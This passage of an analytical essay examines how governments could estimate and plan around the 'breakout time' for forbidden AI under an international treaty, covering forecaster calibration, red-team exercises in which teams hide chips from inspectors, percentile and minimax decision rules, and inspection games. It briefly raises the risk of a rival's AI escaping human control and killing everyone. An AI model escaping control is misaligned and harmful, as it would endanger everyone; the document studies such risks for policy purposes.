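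Good scores on short forecasts may not carry over to long ones. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) analyses the probabilities that professional economists gave for American growth and inflation between 1982 and 2022. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the economists were if anything too cautious. One to two years ahead, their squared errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty implied, although the evidence was weaker for inflation than for growth. Forecasters also seem to stay overconfident despite regular feedback. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts in which experts who received such feedback were on average 53% confident but right only 23% of the time.

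The known quantities also differ from the ones that matter most, so skill at predicting declared chips is only indirect evidence of skill at estimating hidden ones. A false declaration would make the score unreliable. No score on inputs can show whether the formula that combines them is right. For example, an analyst could forecast every data centre perfectly and still be wrong about whether a small laboratory can make a sudden leap.

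### Playing the violator

Governments can also ask a friendly team to act as the cheat. The team might try to move a thousand chips to an unmarked building without the inspectors noticing. Another team might receive a fixed number of chips and try to match a frontier model from two years earlier, which it could do without breaking the treaty's limits. If analysts write down their ranges before each exercise, they can score them against the outcome.

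If a friendly team succeeds in an exercise, it proves that a route exists, and analysts may have to shorten their estimates. Failure is weaker evidence, because the rival may have better people or a cleverer plan. Exercises are better for testing estimates of detection time than of breakout time, because inspectors can search for hidden chips in a few months, but no friendly team can spend four years building forbidden AI to see how long it takes. A team that copies an older model has an unfair advantage, because it knows that the goal is reachable and roughly how others reached it.

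### Independent rival estimates

A second team can estimate the same breakout time without seeing the first team's work. If one team's 90% range is 6 to 18 months and the other's is 24 to 72 months, at least one range must be wrong, and the teams can know this before any breakout happens. They can then look for the input or assumption that caused the difference.

Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence. The published estimates of smuggled chips resemble one another partly because the later ones borrowed from the earlier ones, and two teams that use the same satellite images can be fooled by the same decoy. The choice of teams also matters. In the 1970s the American government had outside experts write a competing estimate of Soviet strategic forces. *Breaking the ONE* (2022), from the Nuclear Proliferation International History Project, examines that episode. If a government picks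 such a panel for its known opinions, the estimate will mostly reflect those opinions.

Rival teams should state their probabilities as numbers from the start. When researchers compared American intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, in which officials bet on events, they had to ask readers what probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that the readers' answers closely tracked their own opinions, so the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

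### Widening a range by past error

If an office knows how far its past forecasts missed, it can correct the next one. Mandel and Barnes tried this on the Canadian forecasts. The analysts had been too cautious, so the researchers made the probabilities more extreme, for instance changing 75% to 90%. The average gap from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

For an overconfident office, the same method widens the range. Here is what it would do to the illustrative distribution if the median and the lognormal shape are right but the spread is too small:

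| Past record | Spread multiplied by | Corrected 90% range | Chance of breakout in under 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 6 to 54 months | 5% |
| Squared errors twice as large as stated | 1.4 | 4 to 85 months | 12% |
| Squared errors four times as large as stated | 2 | 2 to 162 months | 21% |
| Only half of 90% ranges contain the truth | 2.4 | 1.2 to 262 months | 25% |

The last record is typical of untrained people, and correcting for it gives a range close to one month to fifty years, which is too wide to be useful. With that record, a stated risk of 1 in 20 is really 1 in 4.

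The correction adds no information about the rival. It is sound only if the analysts err on this question as they did on others, and basing it on another group's record can make estimates worse. The Canadian analysts were too cautious, so a correction based on Friedman's officials would have made their forecasts less accurate. Mandel and Barnes advise organisations to study their own forecasts first, and warn against fitting a rule to a small sample. They add that readers must be told about any correction, because officials who already discount an office's estimates would otherwise adjust them a second time. An office choosing a row in this table for its breakout estimates will have to rely mainly on its record with inputs and exercises, and should lean towards a wider row if those forecasts covered only a few months.

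## Unequal costs of overestimating and underestimating

Inspectors and military staffs have to plan around one number, however good the estimated range is. In the illustrative distribution, that number could be the median of 18 months, the 5th percentile of 6 months, or something else. The best choice depends on how bad it would be to overestimate or underestimate the breakout time, and a planner can list the consequences of each error in two columns.

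### What each error costs

The first column is for overestimating breakout time, which means believing the rival needs longer than it does. Monitors then search too slowly, and countermeasures take effect after the rival already has the forbidden capability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises a plan under which the United States and China would each sabotage the other's AI project if it came close to superintelligence. It describes the outcome governments fear most, in which American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China could reach superintelligence first and very quickly become an unmatched global power.

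Underestimating breakout time has more drawbacks than overestimating it. One is the expense of faster verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that making most verification methods several times faster costs roughly that many times more. A regime that must find violations within two months would therefore cost about four times as much as one that has eight.

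Underestimating a rival's breakout time can also expose the rival's secrets. Ideally, a compliance test reveals only whether the rival passed. If the result is ambiguous, inspectors may ask for more information, and Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could give away an algorithm. Inspectors who think they have little time will probably ask sooner.

Hurried inspectors will also act on more false alarms. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous finding, from requesting clarification to demanding that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. A government that expects breakout to take 18 months can start by requesting clarification, but one that expects three months may feel it has to start by demanding a shutdown, at a high economic cost to a rival that may be innocent.

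A government in a hurry may even attack. In an example from AI Frontiers, Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistakes this for a dash to superintelligence and starts carrying out sabotage plans, which could lead to retaliation. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) argues that Western agencies exaggerated the Soviet Union's economic strength for decades without starting a war because the American strategy was to deter and contain. Exaggerating Iraq's weapons did far more damage, it argues, because the policy was to strike first. Underestimating breakout time is likewise more dangerous if the planned response is a missile strike than if it is restarting a paused programme.

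Finally, underestimating breakout time may prevent any agreement. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 units of value from mutual restraint compared with a race, but monitoring uses up some of that gain. A shorter response window requires more monitoring to make cheating unattractive. With a window of 12 months, monitoring uses up 0.86 units per country. Below 6.89 months, it uses up more than 1.5, and both countries refuse the agreement. If they put breakout time at 6 months when it was really 12, they would turn down an agreement that would have benefited both and race instead, which in this example raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40%.

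Gan chose these values for illustration. Halving the price of monitoring lowers the limit to 3.45 months. But the price covers only resources, not the danger of letting a rival look inside one's laboratories, so the real limit could be higher.

Worst-case arguments often ignore the costs of underestimating breakout time. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the same criticism of rules that require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Taken strictly, such rules forbid everything, because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A planner who assumes the shortest conceivable breakout time reduces the risk of responding too late but makes false alarms, early attacks and failed negotiations more likely.

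### From two costs to one percentile

Let *x* be the planning figure, and let F(x) be the chance that breakout takes less than *x*. Suppose each month by which *x* exceeds the true breakout time is a month of shortfall, which costs *s* because the response comes too late. Each month by which *x* falls below the true time costs *e* because the response is needlessly fast.

Now lengthen the planning figure by one short month. If breakout takes less than *x*, the shortfall grows by a month, which adds an expected cost of s × F(x). If breakout takes longer, the regime wastes one month less on needless speed, which saves e × (1 − F(x)) on average. Lengthening the figure is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal:

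s × F(x) = e × (1 − F(x)), and therefore F(x) = e/(e + s).

The best planning figure is the percentile e/(e + s). Statisticians have known this since at least the 1960s, according to Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. For the illustrative distribution it gives:

| Cost of a month of shortfall compared with a month of needless speed | Percentile | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
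| Equal | 50th | 18 months |
| 3 to 1 | 25th | 11.5 months |
| 19 to 1 | 5th | 6 months |
| 99 to 1 | 1st | 3.8 months |

Planners don't need to know the ratio precisely. If one official thinks a month of shortfall is 15 times as bad as a month of needless speed and another thinks 25 times, their planning figures are about 6.5 and 5.5 months. The table also shows that a planner who uses the 5th percentile out of habit is right only if a month of shortfall is 19 times as bad as a month of needless speed.

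Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, extends the rule to cases where the costs vary from month to month, including those where both costs depend on the ratio between the planning figure and the truth instead of the difference in months. The rule fails if only one of the costs changes along the scale, as the cost of speed probably does. Suppose the response takes four months. Cutting the planning figure from 12 months to 8 halves the time left for detection from eight months to four, and cutting it from 8 to 6 halves it again. If each halving doubles the cost, as Baker and colleagues suggest, each month costs four times as much to remove in the second cut as in the first. A planner who judged the cost ratio at 12 months and got a planning figure of 6 should therefore judge the ratio again at 6.

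The rule also assumes that the rival will cheat. Faster monitoring costs money whether or not the rival cheats, so if the chance of an attempt is *p*, the best percentile rises to e/(p(e + s)). With a 10% chance of an attempt and a ratio of 19 to 1, this is the 50th percentile, and the planning figure returns from 6 months to 18. But *p* depends on the monitoring. In Gan's model, a calculating rival complies if monitoring is just good enough and cheats if it is slightly worse, so a government that slows its monitoring because *p* is low may raise *p*.

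### When being late by a day is as bad as being late by a year

A monthly penalty makes sense if the damage grows with delay, but less so if the forbidden capability would give the rival permanent dominance. A response a day late would then be as useless as one a year late, so the planner faces a fixed loss, *L*, whenever breakout takes less time than the planning figure.

Lengthening the planning figure by a month now adds *L* times the chance that breakout falls in that particular month, written f(x). The saving on needless speed is the same as before. The two balance when

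f(x) / (1 − F(x)) = e/L.

The left side is approximately the chance that a rival that has not yet broken out will do so in the next month. When the loss is very large, this chance must be tiny, so the planning figure lies far into the lower tail of the distribution.

Two analysts may agree on everything anyone could hope to check and still disagree there. Suppose both give a median of 18 months and a 5th percentile of 6. One uses the illustrative distribution, which allows any time above zero. The other thinks nobody could finish in less than three months, and uses a lognormal distribution for the time beyond that. Their best planning figures are:

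| Fixed loss, measured in months of needless speed | No minimum time | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 months | 4.1 months |
| 1,000 | 1.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 10,000 | 1.1 months | 3.2 months |

With a monthly penalty and a ratio of 19 to 1, both analysts would have chosen 6 months. With a fixed loss of 1,000, one would have planned for less than two months and the other for nearly three and a half. In the distribution without a minimum, the chance of breakout in under 1.9 months is about 1 in 3,000. No realistic track record could test that estimate, since twenty scored forecasts are barely enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk. The estimate comes from the lognormal shape, which the analyst may have chosen mainly for convenience.

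The planner would learn more here by investigating whether a very fast breakout is possible than by refining the median. But if the response takes four months and the planning figure for breakout is two, no monitoring regime can give enough warning, however accurate the estimate. The remaining option is to change the terms of the agreement so that breakout takes longer.

### A three-year target for a one-year need

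A proposal published online in September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, takes this approach. It borrows the idea of a guaranteed breakout time from the Iran deal. Negotiators would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, rather than simply freezing AI at its current level. The proposal defines dangerous capabilities as AI that can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons.

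The author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year, and doesn't think governments need three years to react. The author admits that one year is a somewhat arbitrary figure for how long slow institutions need. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which Finke considers perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, let a party withdraw on six months' notice. If governments needed six months to respond to a violation, a one-year breakout would leave monitors six months to find it.

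The author argues for the longer target because overestimating breakout time is worse than underestimating it. The author would much rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. In both examples the estimate is three times the true value. The author expects large errors because each advance in AI speeds up the next, whereas enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes as much work as enriching the first.

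The proposal contains no probabilities, but the percentile rule can supply some. In the illustrative distribution, the median is also three times the 5th percentile. With the same spread, a three-year median leaves a 5% chance that breakout takes less than a year, and a two-year median leaves a 15% chance. If costs depend on ratios, aiming for three years makes sense when too short a breakout time is 19 times as costly as too long a one, and aiming for two years makes sense when it is about six times as costly.

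Economists use similar reasoning to infer what forecasters care about. *Mincer–Zarnowitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Asymmetric Loss Functions* (2017) finds that the Federal Reserve treats overpredicting economic growth as about 1.5 times as bad as underpredicting it. For a computer manufacturer, forecasting too low was about four times as bad as forecasting too high. The inference is less reliable for a single proposal, because someone can set a cautious target either because they strongly dislike falling short or because they expect large errors. For example, someone who put the 5th percentile at a fifth of the median could choose the same three years with a ratio of only about 7 to 1.

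Gan's example supports the author's preference for lengthening breakout time over cautious planning alone. With the illustrative spread, a median of one year puts the 5th percentile at four months, and both countries would refuse to pay for monitoring that fast. A median of three years puts it at 12 months, and monitoring then uses up 0.86 of each country's 1.5 units of gain. That leaves 0.64 units, so each country would still benefit if the stricter limits took less than about 43% of its gain.

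The proposal leaves open whether they would cost less than that. The author believes AI could be only one to two years from improving itself without human help, so reaching the target would mean undoing some existing progress. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author accepts this loss in a single sentence, without estimating what the models are worth to their users or to the governments that would have to sign. The permitted level could also fall later if somebody leaked a more efficient training method, so companies would be investing in models that a treaty authority might order them to delete.

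Destroying models might also add less time than the author hopes. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and the author estimates that the best of these are only six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Added to one or two years, that gives roughly 18 to 32 months at the current pace. Reaching three years would therefore also require deep cuts in chips, which the author allows for. A country could also secretly keep a copy of a model it had promised to destroy. The country that monitors were worried about would then have a shorter breakout time than those that complied.

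The factor of three is a guess. If the people estimating breakout time were as overconfident as untrained forecasters usually are, a three-year target would leave a 1 in 4 chance of a breakout in under a year.

### Caution counted twice

The percentile rule works only if the analyst reports the distribution honestly. Suppose an analyst who worries about a late response reports 6 months instead of the median of 18, without mentioning that 6 is the 5th percentile. The planner takes it for a best estimate. Believing that shortfall is 19 times as bad as needless speed, the planner divides by three, as the rule would require for a median, and builds a regime for a breakout time of 2 months. In the illustrative distribution, the chance of breakout in under 2 months is about 1 in 2,000, so the planner has acted as if shortfall were about 2,000 times as bad as needless speed.

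This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Gneiting cites a warning from economists that forecasters asked for their "best prediction" may give a mean, a median or a percentile that reflects how bad they think each kind of error is. The person who receives the number cannot tell which of these it is.

RAND's account of Iraq describes how this caution builds up. Intelligence agencies stress dangers because missed disasters lead to inquiries, while false warnings rarely do. Political leaders usually push back because they dislike hearing that their policies will fail. In the case of Iraq, leaders had their own reasons to stress the danger, so the discussion was "between pessimists and greater pessimists".

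*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) found the same problem in American cancer regulation. Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency made a series of cautious assumptions and usually gave the agency's political heads only a "plausible upper bound" on the risk. With this kind of stacked pessimism, doubling each of five factors that are multiplied together makes the result 32 times too high.

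Exaggeration also distorts priorities, because analysts rarely exaggerate every risk equally. Suppose a rival is twice as likely to succeed through hidden data centres as through misuse of declared ones. If analysts double the risk from hidden sites and multiply the risk from declared sites by ten, the declared sites will look two and a half times as dangerous as the hidden ones, and inspectors will focus on the less likely route.

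Officials may eventually notice the exaggeration and start to discount every estimate, including honest ones. An official who has learned to triple every breakout estimate will read an honest median of 18 months as 54 months, even though the rival has a 95% chance of breaking out sooner than that.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that scientists estimate how likely each level of risk is, and that officials separately decide how much weight to give it. In their example, a government that cares most about poor students should give more weight to those students' progress rather than overstate how well a reading programme works for them. For a breakout estimate, analysts would report several labelled percentiles and the government would state its cost ratio openly.

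They also want officials to act on the expected value of a risk. A planner could easily misapply that advice by planning around the expected breakout time, which is 22.5 months in the illustrative distribution. The rival has a 63% chance of being faster than that. The planner should average the losses from being wrong rather than the months, as the percentile rule does.

There is a case for analysts shading their estimates towards danger. RAND argues that their pessimism normally offsets the optimism of political leaders, and that the argument between them usually produces a more balanced view than either would reach alone. Without that pessimism, a government that had staked its reputation on a treaty might hear only what it wanted to hear. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at America's workplace safety agency also disputes the charge that risk assessors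 are too cautious. Breakout forecasts have sometimes underestimated the danger, as when the Soviet intercontinental missile arrived three years before the main American forecast.

But hidden pessimism offsets optimism only if the two are about equal, and analysts cannot count on that. A government looking for a reason to leave a treaty would welcome a short breakout time, and shading the estimate would then add to the political pressure, as it did over Iraq. Analysts have a duty to warn, but they can do so without altering the estimate. If they fear that officials will overlook the lower tail, they can open the report with it: "There is a 5% chance that breakout would take less than 6 months, and we advise planning for that." The planner then knows how cautious the 6-month figure is.

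## Decision rules for choosing a planning figure

The percentile e/(e + s) suits a government that trusts its distribution of breakout times and is willing to act on averages. Some governments will think the probabilities are guesses, or will refuse to gamble when a loss could be permanent. Statisticians and economists have devised several rules for such decisions since the 1930s. Some use no probabilities, and different rules can lead to different planning figures from the same facts.

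### Three regimes and three rules

Suppose a government can choose among three invented monitoring regimes. Light monitoring costs 5 units and lets the government detect a violation and respond within 12 months. Medium monitoring costs 15 and cuts this to 6 months, while intrusive monitoring costs 70 and cuts it to 3. The regimes amount to planning figures of 12, 6 and 3 months. If the rival breaks out before the response takes effect, the government loses another 100 units, however late the response is. Its total cost is then:

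| Regime | Breakout takes 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 105 | 105 | 5 |
| Medium | 115 | 15 | 15 |
| Intrusive | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Under minimax, the planner finds the highest cost in each row and chooses the regime where that cost is lowest. The highest costs are 105, 115 and 70, so the planner chooses intrusive monitoring. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) that a minimax choice exists under fairly weak conditions. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011) traces the idea to a 1939 paper and reports that Wald thought minimax reasonable when the decision-maker has no prior probabilities or does not know them.

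Under minimax regret, the planner first works out each regime's regret, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest regime for a given breakout time. If breakout takes 6 to 12 months, medium monitoring is cheapest at 15. Light monitoring costs 105, so its regret is 90.

| Regime | Regret at 3 to 6 months | At 6 to 12 months | Over 12 months | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 35 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
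| Medium | 45 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Intrusive | 0 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

The planner now chooses medium monitoring. This version comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage called the quantity "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional, but Wald used "loss" for the outright cost, so readers of both need to check which meaning applies.

Savage thought minimizing the largest outright loss was untenable because it makes evidence useless. In his example, a person has a ladder that might be defective. A new ladder costs little, but a fall would do serious harm, so under Wald's version the person throws the ladder away, no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound.

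The same thing happens with the monitoring regimes. Suppose a test could show with 99% reliability whether the rival needs more than six months. The government could use medium monitoring if the test indicated a slow rival and intrusive monitoring otherwise. The average loss would be about 16 against a slow rival and 70.45 against a fast one. A minimax planner would reject this plan and accept a loss of 70 in every case, because 70.45 is higher. The plan's highest average regret is only about 11, so a planner who minimizes regret would use the test.

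The third rule is to weight each option's possible costs by their probabilities and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Savage's book also gives the best-known defence of using personal probabilities when there is no record of frequencies. In the illustrative distribution, breakout has a 5% probability of taking less than 6 months, a 22% probability of taking 6 to 12 months, and a 73% probability of taking longer. The expected cost is 32 for light monitoring, 20 for medium and 70 for intrusive, so the planner chooses medium monitoring, as under minimax regret.

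### Several distributions at once

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) provides a rule for a planner who can list a few plausible distributions but cannot settle on one. It starts from Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds black and red balls in an unknown mix. People who can win $100 by betting on a colour tend to prefer the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. This suggests they think black and red are each less than 50% likely in the second urn. No single probability can explain that preference, because the two chances must add up to 100%.

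Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by proposing that people consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If the second urn could hold anything from 30 to 70 black balls, the lowest expected payoff of a bet on either colour is $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

For monitoring, the planner works out each regime's expected cost under every candidate distribution and looks at the highest. Take the illustrative distribution and the earlier leap model, with its median of 6 months:

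| Regime | Expected cost, illustrative distribution | Expected cost, leap model | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 32 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| Intrusive | 70 | 75 | 75 |

The planner again chooses medium monitoring. This rule is the same as expected cost if the list contains only one distribution, and it becomes minimax if the list contains every conceivable distribution, including one that makes the worst case certain. The dispute is therefore about which distributions to include. If the leap model had a median of 4.5 months and the same relative spread, medium monitoring would cost 90 at worst and intrusive monitoring 87, so the planner would switch to intrusive.

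Medium monitoring has the lowest expected loss under both distributions in the table, so analysts who disagree about leaps can still agree on the policy. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes this case from a harder one, in which an option is best only when people compare the worst expected results. The harder case arises if the loss from a late response doubles to 200. Under the illustrative distribution, the expected loss is then 25 for medium monitoring and 71 for intrusive monitoring. Under the leap model, it is 115 for medium and 80 for intrusive. A planner who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler chooses intrusive monitoring because its worst expected loss is lower, even if almost nobody believes in the leap model.

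Savage proposed another compromise for groups whose members have the same values but different probabilities, as jurors are supposed to. Each member works out how far every option falls short of the one that member thinks best, and the group picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the loss is 200, the believer in leaps thinks medium monitoring falls 35 short of the best option, and the other analyst thinks intrusive monitoring falls 46 short, so the group chooses medium. Savage admitted that his rule ignores how many members hold each opinion and gives members a reason to lie about their probabilities. An intelligence agency that wanted intrusive monitoring could get it by exaggerating the chance of a leap.

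### Which cases are on the list

So far, the table of costs has left out a breakout in under 3 months, to which the illustrative distribution gives a chance of 0.4%. None of the regimes is fast enough for it. Adding it as a fourth case gives:

| Regime | Cost if breakout takes under 3 months | Highest cost | Highest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 105 | 105 | 90 | 32 |
| Medium | 115 | 115 | 45 | 20 |
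| Intrusive | 170 | 170 | 65 | 70 |

A minimax planner now switches from intrusive to light monitoring, because every regime fails in the new case and light monitoring costs the least. Someone who had argued for the most expensive regime out of caution would have to accept the least cautious one, only because a colleague pointed out a remote danger that no regime could prevent.

The planner could leave out cases that no regime can handle, since the choice of regime doesn't affect whether the rival wins them. This is a sensible fix, but the planner still makes an unstated judgement of probability when deciding whether a breakout in 3 to 4 months is realistic enough to list.

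The other two rules still lead to medium monitoring. In the new case the regimes differ only in what the government spent on them, so the regrets are 0, 10 and 65, which are no higher than before. Expected cost hardly changes because the new case is so unlikely.

Minimax regret is sensitive in a different way, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose somebody proposes a sabotage plan that costs 30. It would stop a fast project concentrated in one large building but fail against slower projects spread over many small ones. Its total cost would be 30 if breakout takes 3 to 6 months and 130 if it takes longer. A planner using any of the three rules would reject it, but it lowers the best achievable cost in the fast case from 70 to 30, which raises the regret of medium monitoring there from 45 to 85. The highest regret of intrusive monitoring is still 65,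 so the planner switches from medium to intrusive monitoring.

Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares the behaviour to that of a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. He answers that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. He regards it as a rule of thumb for when probabilities are too vague to use.

### How large the loss has to be

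A loss of 100 is only about one and a half times the price of intrusive monitoring. People who favour worst-case planning for AI usually have much greater losses in mind. Under expected cost, medium monitoring beats light once a late response costs more than about 45 units, because the saving of 10 units no longer makes up for a 22-point increase in the chance of being late. Intrusive monitoring costs 55 more than medium and cuts the chance of being late from 5% to 0.4%, so it becomes the best choice when

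0.0463 × L > 55, or L > 1,190 approximately.

The other rules have lower thresholds:

| Rule | Loss above which the planner chooses intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|
| Minimax, without the case of breakout in under 3 months | 65 |
| Minimax, with that case | Never |
| Minimax regret | 120 |
| Highest expected cost under the two distributions | 122 |
| Expected cost, with a 10% chance that the leap model is right | 630 |
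| Expected cost, illustrative distribution | 1,190 |

If each unit were a billion dollars, the last threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. Most governments would probably value the permanent loss of their independence at well above that. A planner can therefore defend severe caution by multiplying a small probability by a very large loss, without claiming that probabilities don't matter. Another advantage of this argument is that evidence can change its conclusion. If inspections showed that the chance of breakout in 3 to 6 months was 0.5% instead of 4.6%, the threshold would rise to 11,000 units, or about $11 trillion.

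### An opponent who chooses

Wald described the statistician's problem as a game against Nature. According to Giocoli, he conceded that Nature hardly wants to do harm, but thought it reasonable to act as if it did. A rival state does have intentions, and it can wait until inspectors have left and use the route they watch least. If inspectors concentrate on the most likely route, the rival may therefore use another.

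Researchers study this problem with inspection games, a branch of game theory. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the branch to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally leads the other side to comply, assuming that any violation would be strategic.

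In a simple case, inspectors can visit a site once in two months. The rival can violate the agreement in either month, and it sees whether the inspectors came in the first. The inspectors score 1 if they catch a violation, −1 if they miss one and 0 if the rival complies. Let *p* be the chance that they visit in the first month. If the rival violates the agreement immediately, their average score is

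p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If the rival waits, it can cheat safely in the second month whenever the inspectors have used up their visit, which gives them −1. When the visit is still to come, the rival complies and they score 0. Their average is therefore −p. The inspectors do best by making the two averages equal:

2p − 1 = −p, and therefore p = 1/3.

Visiting in the first month with probability 1/3 gives an average score of −1/3 whatever the rival does. Under any fixed schedule, the rival would choose the month without a visit, and the score would be −1.

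*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) solves versions of the game with more periods, inspections and intended violations. Both sides randomize while some inspections remain but too few to cover every period. If the inspectors can commit in advance to their random strategy, the rival complies until the inspections run out.

These games justify minimax reasoning about where and when to inspect, because the rival chooses its route and timing. It has much less control over how long its research takes. Any rival that cheats would like to finish within three months, but its chips, methods and luck determine whether it can. It could shorten the time by hiding more chips before it starts, but chips are expensive and every shipment risks exposure. A minimax planner who looks only at the fastest column treats the rival as if it could choose its abilities.

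The rival does know those abilities better than outsiders do. Suppose it knows its breakout time exactly and cheats only when it would beat the regime. Under medium monitoring, it would then cheat in 5% of cases and succeed every time. The expected cost of medium monitoring would still be 20, because the government would suffer the loss in the same cases as if the rival always cheated, so the rival's better knowledge is not an argument for minimax.

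A rival that attempts breakout only when it will succeed is more dangerous to a planner who discounts the risk. If the planner multiplies a 5% chance of an attempt by a 5% chance that breakout takes less than six months, they get a 0.25% chance of a successful breakout. The true chance is 5%, because every attempt succeeds.

The rival's aims also need not be the opposite of the planner's. In the two-player games behind Wald's proofs, whatever one side gains the other loses. In Gan's model, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 units to each country. If one country breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. The rival is therefore tempted to cheat but isn't trying to do as much harm as possible, and a moderate chance of timely detection may deter it. A government that prepared for a rival intent on harming it would probably pay for more monitoring than it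 needed.

### Harsanyi's objection and the problem of guesses

The economist John Harsanyi thought that nobody could live by minimax, since it would rule out even crossing a street. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, calls the rule "maximin" and gives the example of a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a flight. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job.

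Harsanyi's deeper objection is that minimax makes the decision depend entirely on an unlikely event, however small its probability. In the three-column table, a minimax planner pays 70 for intrusive monitoring whether the chance of a breakout in 3 to 6 months is one in two or one in a million. If someone rules out a breakout that early completely, the planner switches to medium monitoring and pays 15.

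Harsanyi was attacking John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. He accepted that maximin leads to sensible decisions only when it gives nearly the same results as maximizing expected utility. This is true of the monitoring regimes in the three-column table. Both rules lead to intrusive monitoring if a late response costs 2,000 units. If it costs 100, they disagree, and the minimax planner spends 70 when medium monitoring would have cost 20 on average.

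A defender of minimax can reply that the traveller knows roughly how often planes crash, while nobody knows how often secret AI projects succeed within six months. Wald recommended the rule for cases like this, where the probabilities are unknown. The reply has some force against a planner who claims to know that the chance is 5%, but the illustrative figures could be badly wrong without changing the choice among these regimes. With a loss of 100, medium monitoring has a lower expected cost than intrusive monitoring unless the chance of breakout in 3 to 6 months is above 55%, and a lower expected cost than light monitoring unless the chance of breakout in 6 to 12 months is below 10%.

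Minimax can also involve an implicit guess about probability. Giocoli reports Wald's result that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice on average for some probability distribution. With a loss of 100, a planner who pays for intrusive monitoring acts as if the chance of breakout in 3 to 6 months were at least 55%. A planner who rejects a 5% estimate as baseless has at least as much reason to doubt the 55% implied by that choice.

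Savage gave a milder defence of minimax regret. He wrote that people who are too unsure of their own probabilities to rely on them can reasonably choose an option that guarantees a small regret whatever happens. This works when the guaranteed maximum is small compared with the regret the alternatives risk. The maximum regret is 45 for medium monitoring, 65 for intrusive and 90 for light, so the guarantee is not worth much here. In the preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the statistical devices he considered ill-founded.

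### When the loss is extinction or permanent subordination

Harsanyi's traveller risks only one life. A government that responds too late to an AI breakout might leave its country permanently under a rival's control, or the rival's AI might escape control and kill everyone. Deciding by averages is easier to accept when later decisions can make up for bad luck in an earlier one, which would be impossible after either of these losses.

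That is a good reason to assign a very large loss. If a late response carries a loss of 100,000 units, intrusive monitoring has an expected loss of about 440, compared with more than 5,000 for medium monitoring. Some people treat extinction as infinitely bad. Every regime then has an infinite expected loss, because each has some chance of being too late, so expected loss cannot rank them. Minimax cannot rank them either if the list includes a breakout too fast for all three, because all three then have the same worst outcome. The planner can still choose the regime with the smallest chance of disaster, but this requires the probabilities that minimax was supposed to make unnecessary.

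The most intrusive monitoring may not give the smallest chance of disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an uncoordinated race could end in a great-power war or a loss of control over AI, either of which would severely harm both sides. Moving from medium to intrusive monitoring lowers the chance of a late response by 4.6 percentage points. In Gan's example, a race raises the chance of catastrophe by 30 points. If intrusive inspections made the rival 20 percentage points more likely to refuse the agreement, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 6 points. Intrusive monitoring would then be more dangerous than medium monitoring, even if every late response led to catastrophe. On that assumption, the two risks balance when the chance of refusal rises by about 15 points.

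Avoiding extinction and avoiding subordination can also require opposite responses. Suppose a government in Gan's example discovers in time that its rival is cheating. If it waits, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the rival gains control if there is no catastrophe. If it restarts its programme, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%, but the government keeps an even share of control in the race that follows. Minimax can't settle the choice, because either option could end in extinction. Ranking subordination as the worse outcome doesn't help, since the government could restart and still lose the race.

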